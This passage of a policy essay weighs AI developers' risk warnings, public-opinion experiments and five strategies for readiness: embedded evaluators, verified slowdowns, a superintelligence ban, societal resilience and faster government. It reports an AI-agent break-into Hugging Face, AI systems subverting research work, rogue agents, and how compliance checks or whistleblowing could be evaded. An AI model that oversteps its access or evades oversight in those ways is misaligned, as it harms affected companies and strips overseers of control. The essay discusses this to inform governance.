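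The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. *Law Proofing the Future* warns instead that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may write rules that large companies can later use to their advantage. Both could happen. For example, a company might oppose a law, lose, and then supply most of the advice on how to enforce it.

### Do the messages change people's minds?

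Experiments can show better than elections whether a message caused a change in opinion or only came before it, because researchers randomly assign the messages. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present effects on society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more.

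This is good evidence against the common criticism that developers' talk of extinction distracts the public from problems such as discrimination and fraud. It applies only to the public, however, because a parliamentary committee with time for one AI bill has to choose which problems to address, even though people can worry about both at once.

Longer texts can also change opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about AI's catastrophic risks. Afterwards, they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change versus no change, were about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. Both are strong evidence that answers changed, but they don't measure how large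 the change was.

These results warrant caution because nobody in this part of the study read a neutral text for comparison, and the questions about safety testing differed before and after the reading. The articles also had no clear effect on whether people thought humans could lose control of AI, although that is the danger developers most often warn about.

In the main experiment, 718 other people read descriptions of AI with or without human terms, such as "how they think". The wording made little or no difference on most questions. This suggests that, at least in a single sitting, a developer's claims influence readers more than its use of words like "thinks".

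Optimistic messages can also change people's views on policy. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans, telling some about AI's environmental benefits and others about its environmental harms. The positive message reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. This is the closest experimental parallel to Altman's testimony about climate change because it shows how a claim about benefits affects views on policy.

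Messages about China have had less effect. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 2018 survey experiment in which most messages about an arms race hardly changed Americans' preferences. One message reduced by 27% their agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, and made them more likely to see such investment as incompatible with cooperation.

None of these experiments tested whether a warning is more persuasive when it comes from a developer. A developer's warning might be more persuasive because developers know their own systems, or less persuasive because people distrust them. A simple test would be to show two groups the same warning, attributed to Amodei for one group and to a university scientist for the other. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people read a message, whereas voters hear many conflicting messages over several years.

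News coverage suggests that the public was hearing extreme hopes and fears about AI long before today's developers became prominent. *Method, Mind, and Morality* describes an analysis of 30 years of New York Times articles, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hopes for health care. More recently, Gilardi and colleagues sorted AI news into four stories: existential risk, the case for accelerating, immediate harms to society, and a balance of risks. Developers now tell versions of several of these stories, for which an audience already existed.

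### What did lawmakers respond to this autumn?

Some politicians cite the companies' warnings. After Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote in November that people might lose control of superintelligence, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists at AI companies "need to warn us" before Congress regulates the companies. She called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, Giella reports.

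Ansari already held her position before Wang's warning, so the warning cannot have convinced her. In September, she and 40 other representatives had called on Trump to lead international work on AI safety, and she had supported regulation that included the proposed superintelligence ban. She used the warning as further support. Earlier warnings from inside the companies may have helped form her position, but her November statement is not evidence that they did.

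Other proposals have more to do with what AI systems have done. The AI Kill Switch Act, from one Democrat and one Republican in the House, would require developers to maintain a way to suspend or shut down their systems in an emergency. Four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, launched a plan that includes a framework for stopping rogue agents. California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the break-in, and Britain's October announcement on emergencies with AI agents also followed it.

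Here too, lawmakers relied on a company for some of the evidence, since only OpenAI had full records of the attack. But OpenAI was reporting an incident that had harmed another company, which is very different from inventing a danger.

Many votes on AI had little to do with superintelligence. Congress has at least 99 bills related to AI, according to a count cited by the Project On Government Oversight, and about half aim to reduce some kind of harm. The ballot measures in November were about data centres, which voters can see for themselves. This suggests that the developers' warnings were not the main cause of the backlash, because they hardly mention the issue on which voters were most active.

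The companies' influence is therefore easiest to see in debates about dangers that only they can observe. A legislator who wants to know whether AI will soon automate AI research has few sources other than companies such as Anthropic, whereas voters can see for themselves what they pay for electricity.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Many critics think the warnings serve the companies that issue them. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said of Anthropic's June post, "I don’t think it’s a genuine call to slow down." The post appeared days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were joining a "hype train".

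Some critics also accuse companies of exaggerating the danger to get rules that hurt their competitors. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports that some lawmakers suspect Anthropic of this. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, explained the motive: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Zuckerberg similarly criticises people who say AI is so dangerous that only a few should control it, though he competes with the companies he has in mind.

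Safety rules could plausibly hurt small developers more than large ones. If every developer had to pay $5 million a year for safety audits, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on them, while one with $10 million would spend half. Exempting small developers avoids this problem, and the California and New York laws apply their main requirements only to large ones. Chan and colleagues also think strict reporting and auditing rules are most justified for companies whose AI is best at AI research. Those rules would apply to Anthropic and OpenAI, so they would be a poor way to hinder small rivals, though they could still hurt a competitor that was about to catch up.

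One reply is that fear of superintelligence is also common among scientists outside the companies, who have nothing to sell. This would be hard to explain if the fear were only a sales technique. Most of Chan's co-authors, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Dawn Song and Andrew Barto, work at universities or independent institutes. Bengio and Russell called for a pause in 2023, more than three years before Anthropic filed to sell shares.

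This reply supports the general worry better than it supports the recent claims about speed. Hinton and Bengio can judge for themselves whether a system much smarter than people would be dangerous. But like everyone else, they have to rely on Anthropic for its figure of 26%, so 22 people using the company's data are not independent sources for that figure.

Another reply is that some warnings have cost the companies money, so a company that wanted only to impress its customers would have had reason to say less. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview and gave up whatever it would have earned from a general release. Then officials, after hearing for two months about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models, forced two newer ones off the market for 19 days.

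But a company can also lose money now in the hope of gaining more later, and Scientific American notes that some sceptics think Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for this reason. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue it gave up or whether the publicity made up for it. The loss makes the warning more credible than one that cost nothing, but it doesn't show whether the warning was accurate.

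A developer's motives matter less when outsiders can check its claims. Anthropic had a commercial reason to say that AI was speeding up its research, but METR's assessment supports the company on this point. No outside evaluator, including METR, has been able to test whether superintelligence is close, so on that question lawmakers still have to decide how far to believe people who would profit from building it.

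## What could make society readier, and at what cost?

Five broad strategies could make society readier: opening AI companies to outside inspection, slowing AI development by agreement, prohibiting superintelligence, strengthening society's defences and speeding up government. With outside inspection, lawmakers would not have to take the companies at their word. Slowing development or prohibiting superintelligence would lengthen H, the time before a new capability does harm. Inspection and faster government would shorten R, the time society needs to respond. Stronger defences could do some of both.

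### Seeing inside the companies

Governments could require frontier developers to report how much of their research AI does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, what AI systems have permission to do and how often those systems subvert the work. No single measure is reliable. For example, a company might employ fewer researchers because AI has replaced them or because the company is short of money. But regulators have good reason to worry if a company lets AI make more high-stakes decisions while people find more defects in AI's work.

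Several of the measures concern what Chan, Padarath and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. Suppose a company makes 1,000 code changes a week that are risky enough to need a human check, and staff check 900 of them, leaving a gap of 100. If AI then produces 3,000 risky changes a week and staff check 1,200, the company can truthfully report that it checks more changes than before, but the gap has grown to 1,800.

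Companies would not want competitors to see such figures, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined across the industry. Combined figures could hide the company that matters most. If AI did 20% of the research at four companies and 90% at a fifth, the average would be only 34%. Officials would therefore need each company's figures, even if they published only the average.

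They would also need somebody to check the figures. Outside testers have usually examined a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

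Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access in the autumn. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the evaluators have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions. METR may tell readers when Anthropic has removed something and whether a finding depended on it.

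OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, with access only to what the agreed questions require. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation.

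*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo's reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

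A dispute in Britain shows how much redactions matter. On 27 November, a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that Anthropic could share the material in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

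Some critics think embedded evaluators are worse than useless. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's work at Anthropic from August to October amounted to about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny, though it took no payment.

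The best answer is to keep the access and make it compulsory. In their September paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require evaluators inside certain companies, as they do in banking. American bank examiners are paid by an agency that charges the banks fees, so no bank chooses or pays its own examiner. AI has nothing similar yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled system for funding evaluators and no standard for what they may see. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they examine. That describes METR better than Accenture, a consulting firm that earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

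Voluntary access can also be selective. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

In an intelligence explosion, four months would be a long time to wait for Apollo's findings. Evaluators inside the company might still notice a sudden change within days, but only if they watched continuously. Noticing it would help only if they could call an official with the power to act, and at present they can mainly publish a report.

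### Slowing down together

Such an official would need something to enforce, such as a verified pause, in which several developers or states agree to hold back and check that the others do too. Anthropic has said it would expect to join one.

The parties would first have to agree on what triggers the pause, which would be difficult. Suppose developers had agreed to pause once AI progress reached twice its earlier pace. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so whether the pause began would have depended on the method of analysis. Developers would need to choose the method beforehand, appoint a judge and set a deadline for the ruling. They would also have to decide whether a company must stop while the judge considers the case, because otherwise a company that wanted to continue could argue about statistics for months.

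*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to examine how states could check compliance with AI agreements. Inspectors would have to confirm that data centres are doing what their operators declare, and that nobody is using undeclared chips. The paper describes six ways to do this. Security features in chips could record how the chips are used. Separate devices could intercept data passing between chips, or measure physical signs of activity such as electricity use. States could also rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and their own intelligence agencies.

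Some of this is simple accounting. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips at full power for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days. If its declared projects account for only 240,000, inspectors would ask about the other 60,000, which is enough to run 2,000 chips in secret for the whole month. Baker and colleagues note that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do with nuclear weapons.

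Baker and colleagues think the six methods could eventually give states confidence in an agreement, but many of the devices do not exist yet, and a determined state could probably get round the technical methods until researchers improve them. The methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowing, could start soonest. If a secret project needs 100 people and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). With ten people the chance falls to 18%, and the organisers would presumably choose the ten most loyal. So if AI took over most of the research, whistleblowers would be a much weaker safeguard.

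More efficient software causes a similar problem. Baker and colleagues' methods cover projects that use thousands of chips for several months. If training efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need about 400 in three years. An agreement that limited large training runs but not research into better algorithms would therefore become steadily harder to verify.

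AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a much larger slowdown. In its scenario, Plan A, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen. AI would keep improving in the meantime. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes companies in several countries developing AI over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, under a "verified slowdown".

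According to Rodriguez and Cox, the deal would ban runaway intelligence explosions and use the extra years to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, a commentary on the plan, explains that the deal would also make AI research transparent and let other companies and countries catch up near the frontier. This should reduce the fear that one state will suddenly pull ahead. But if the published research included more efficient ways to train AI, a secret project would need fewer chips. Much depends on whether the most dangerous progress continues to require large data centres until 2040, as the plan assumes.

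None of this could be put in place within a month. If an intelligence explosion began next year, states might have whistleblowers and intelligence agencies but few trustworthy devices. Technical standards would help, and Britain plans to propose some. The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister's written answer of 3 December.

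Opponents of a slowdown say it would delay AI's benefits, and they are right that people could die as a result. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would immediately prevent half of those deaths, which is very optimistic given how long drug trials take. A year's delay would then lead to 30 million deaths. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. But if people wasted the year, they would lose a year of benefits and face the same danger afterwards.

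Plan A's supporters also deny that slowing down means giving up prosperity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." Rodriguez and Cox report that economic growth would still roughly double every year under the plan.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and there is strong public support. Hinton and Bengio were among the early signatories. Unlike Plan A, the statement sets no date for superintelligence. It also does not specify who would decide when scientists agree, so a ban could last a few years or indefinitely.

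The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to legislate now. Its founder, Miotti (2026), argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that they should not wait for "another warning shot". Losing control of a superintelligent AI could be irreversible, so people might have no chance to pass a better law afterwards.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), an article in Reason magazine, objects to the bill and reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority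 for the next Congress.

The narrower ban may reflect how hard it is to define superintelligence in law. Legislators could choose among several definitions:

| What the law bans | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI that outperforms everyone at nearly everything | It matches what people fear | Nobody can test for it until somebody has built it |
| AI with certain warning signs, such as skill at AI research | The law applies earlier | It may cover useful systems that people already have |
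| Training runs above a certain size | A company knows the size before it starts | Better software makes smaller runs just as powerful |
| AI that builds its own successors | It targets the likeliest route to a sudden jump | A company could keep a few people nominally in charge |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes combining several of these. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of calculations in a training run, track AI chips and restrict dangerous research, while people kept access to today's useful AI. A run on 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion calculations a second for 90 days, takes about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. If software kept improving at the same pace, a limit set at that level would have to fall to about a sixth of its original value within a year to remain equally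 strict. The limits on research are meant to slow software improvement, but a new algorithm can fit on a few pages and is much easier to hide than a data centre.

One clear advantage of a prohibition is that, if AI progress becomes very fast, nobody has to decide during the emergency whether to stop. But the prohibition must already be in force by then, with inspectors who can enforce it. A law that Congress passed after a company had built superintelligence might come too late.

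If the United States alone banned superintelligence, another country might build it, so the international proposal starts with both the United States and China. A national ban would still gain some time if the company it stopped was well ahead, because its rivals would have to make the remaining discoveries themselves. Those rivals would also feel less pressure to hurry. But a government would be taking a serious risk if it relied on them to use the time carefully.

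### Stronger defences

People can strengthen society's defences without agreeing on how fast AI will advance. OpenAI wants governments to support an "AI resilience ecosystem" whether progress is gradual or sudden. It compares this with computer security, where people developed encryption, standards, monitoring and emergency teams rather than relying on a single company or law to make the internet safe. Together, these reduced the danger to a level that society could live with.

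Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience, but for a different reason. They doubt anyone can predict AI's dangers well enough to prevent them at the source, and they worry that keeping AI in a few hands would create single points of failure. OpenAI sees good defences as compatible with letting today's AI spread under few new rules. A reader can accept the need for defences without accepting either view of regulation.

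Software most needs people to repair the flaws that AI finds. Governments and companies that depend on open-source code could pay more people to maintain it and replace the oldest programs with ones written in languages that prevent common mistakes.

Two modest defences against a virus can be strong in combination. Suppose each person who catches an airborne virus infects three others. If masks halve transmission and cleaner indoor air cuts what is left by 40%, each person infects 0.9 others (3 × 0.5 × 0.6), and the outbreak shrinks even without a vaccine. Neither measure would be enough on its own. Reusable masks at $30 each for two million essential workers would cost $60 million, though the air filters would cost far more. Chan and colleagues also recommend funding better medical treatments against viruses designed with AI.

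Public services need ways to keep running when their computers fail or demand rises suddenly. A hospital could keep paper copies of its most important records and practise using them for a day. An unemployment office could arrange for extra staff and simpler forms so it could pay ten times as many claims if AI displaced workers quickly.

Defences that already exist work however fast AI advances, but society could not build many new ones during an intelligence explosion. Defences cannot reverse a permanent loss of control. Secure computers might make it harder for a rogue AI to spread, but relying on them would be unwise if the AI finds flaws better than any person. Some of the money spent on defences might be wasted, although masks also help against ordinary influenza and software patches also stop ordinary criminals.

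### Faster government

Governments could also use AI to respond faster. Officials might have it compare thousands of incident reports, find contradictions in a draft law or estimate how a shutdown would affect hospitals. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop, before an emergency, safe ways to do this.

Suppose a regulator needs 120 days to make a rule: 60 to study the evidence and write a draft, 30 to hear from the public and 30 for ministers to decide. If AI did the studying and drafting in a day, the rule would take 61 days. Shortening the process much further would mean giving the public less time to object or ministers less time to think, so governments would have to make a political choice about which delays a democracy can do without.

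The agencies would need secure systems, usable records and staff who can tell when AI is wrong. They would also need more than one supplier. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June, an agency that relied on them would have lost its tools within hours. A regulator that used Claude to examine Anthropic's safety reports would have a more awkward problem, because Anthropic trained Claude.

The greatest danger is that AI could help a few leaders seize power. Governments depend on many people, such as clerks, tax inspectors and soldiers, who may refuse to obey illegal orders. Chan and colleagues warn that automating these jobs could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs. An AI official would not resign in protest or contact a journalist unless someone had built it to do such things.

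Chan and colleagues suggest several safeguards. Governments could require their AI systems to obey the law and could publish the instructions that govern them. Legislatures could use their own AI tools to scrutinise the executive, and citizens could use AI to contest unlawful decisions. These measures would help most against clear abuses and would be less reliable when the law was uncertain, as in June, when the government restricted Anthropic's models on a doubtful legal basis. AI systems would be poor safeguards if they accepted every doubtful order, but refusing them all could paralyse a government in an emergency.

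### Where the strategies conflict

| Strategy | What must exist first | If AI advances very fast | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing inside companies | Legal access, enough evaluators and an official who can act | Helps if monitoring is continuous | Trade secrets could leak |
| Slowing down together | Triggers, a judge and ways to check compliance | Helps only if prepared beforehand | AI's benefits arrive later |
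| Prohibition | A workable definition and support from other countries | Helps only if already in force | Benefits may be lost for decades |
| Stronger defences | Money, equipment and trained staff | Existing defences help, except against a permanent loss of control | Some spending may prove unnecessary |
| Faster government | Secure AI and officials who can check it | Speeds up analysis more than public consent | Power could gather in fewer hands |

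The sharpest conflict is between emergency powers and checks on power. A government that can halt AI research within hours could also abuse that power, for instance by exempting a company it favours. If it had also automated much of its administration, fewer officials would be able to object. Baker and colleagues see a similar risk in chips that inspectors can switch off remotely, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

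Legislators could reduce the danger by applying a halt to every company above the same threshold, letting courts review it, and making it expire after 30 days unless the legislature renews it. The 30-day period can work even during an intelligence explosion, because an effective halt also slows the explosion. Officials need to hurry only when they order the halt, and judges and legislators can then take a normal amount of time to decide whether to continue it.

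Openness conflicts with slowing down. If the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report really would help its rivals, publishing everything could speed up a race. But if only the companies and a few officials see the evidence, the public has to trust the people who benefit most from secrecy. Byrne's proposal to show the full report to a parliamentary committee in confidence is a reasonable compromise, though members would have to ask voters to support measures whose reasons they couldn't fully explain.

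People who emphasise resilience often want many users to have powerful AI, whereas a prohibition would keep the most powerful systems from everyone. A temporary slowdown would conflict less with that goal. Software maintainers already have thousands of reported flaws to fix, and today's models could help them for years. A pause in training new models would give them time to catch up, as long as attackers' models stopped improving too.

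Governments might also want to exempt themselves from a pause. An army or tax authority that depended on AI would have a strong reason to keep improving it. But a rival state would probably not accept a pause that excluded military data centres, and inspecting them would mean letting foreigners measure some of a country's most secret work. Baker and colleagues' methods are designed to protect such secrets, which is one reason research on these methods matters even to governments that don't intend to pause yet.

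All five strategies would compete for the same people. Someone who understands frontier AI well enough to inspect Anthropic could also verify a treaty, write a legal definition of superintelligence, test a ministry's AI system or help hospitals prepare for an attack. Training more of these people takes years, and most who already have the skills work for AI companies.
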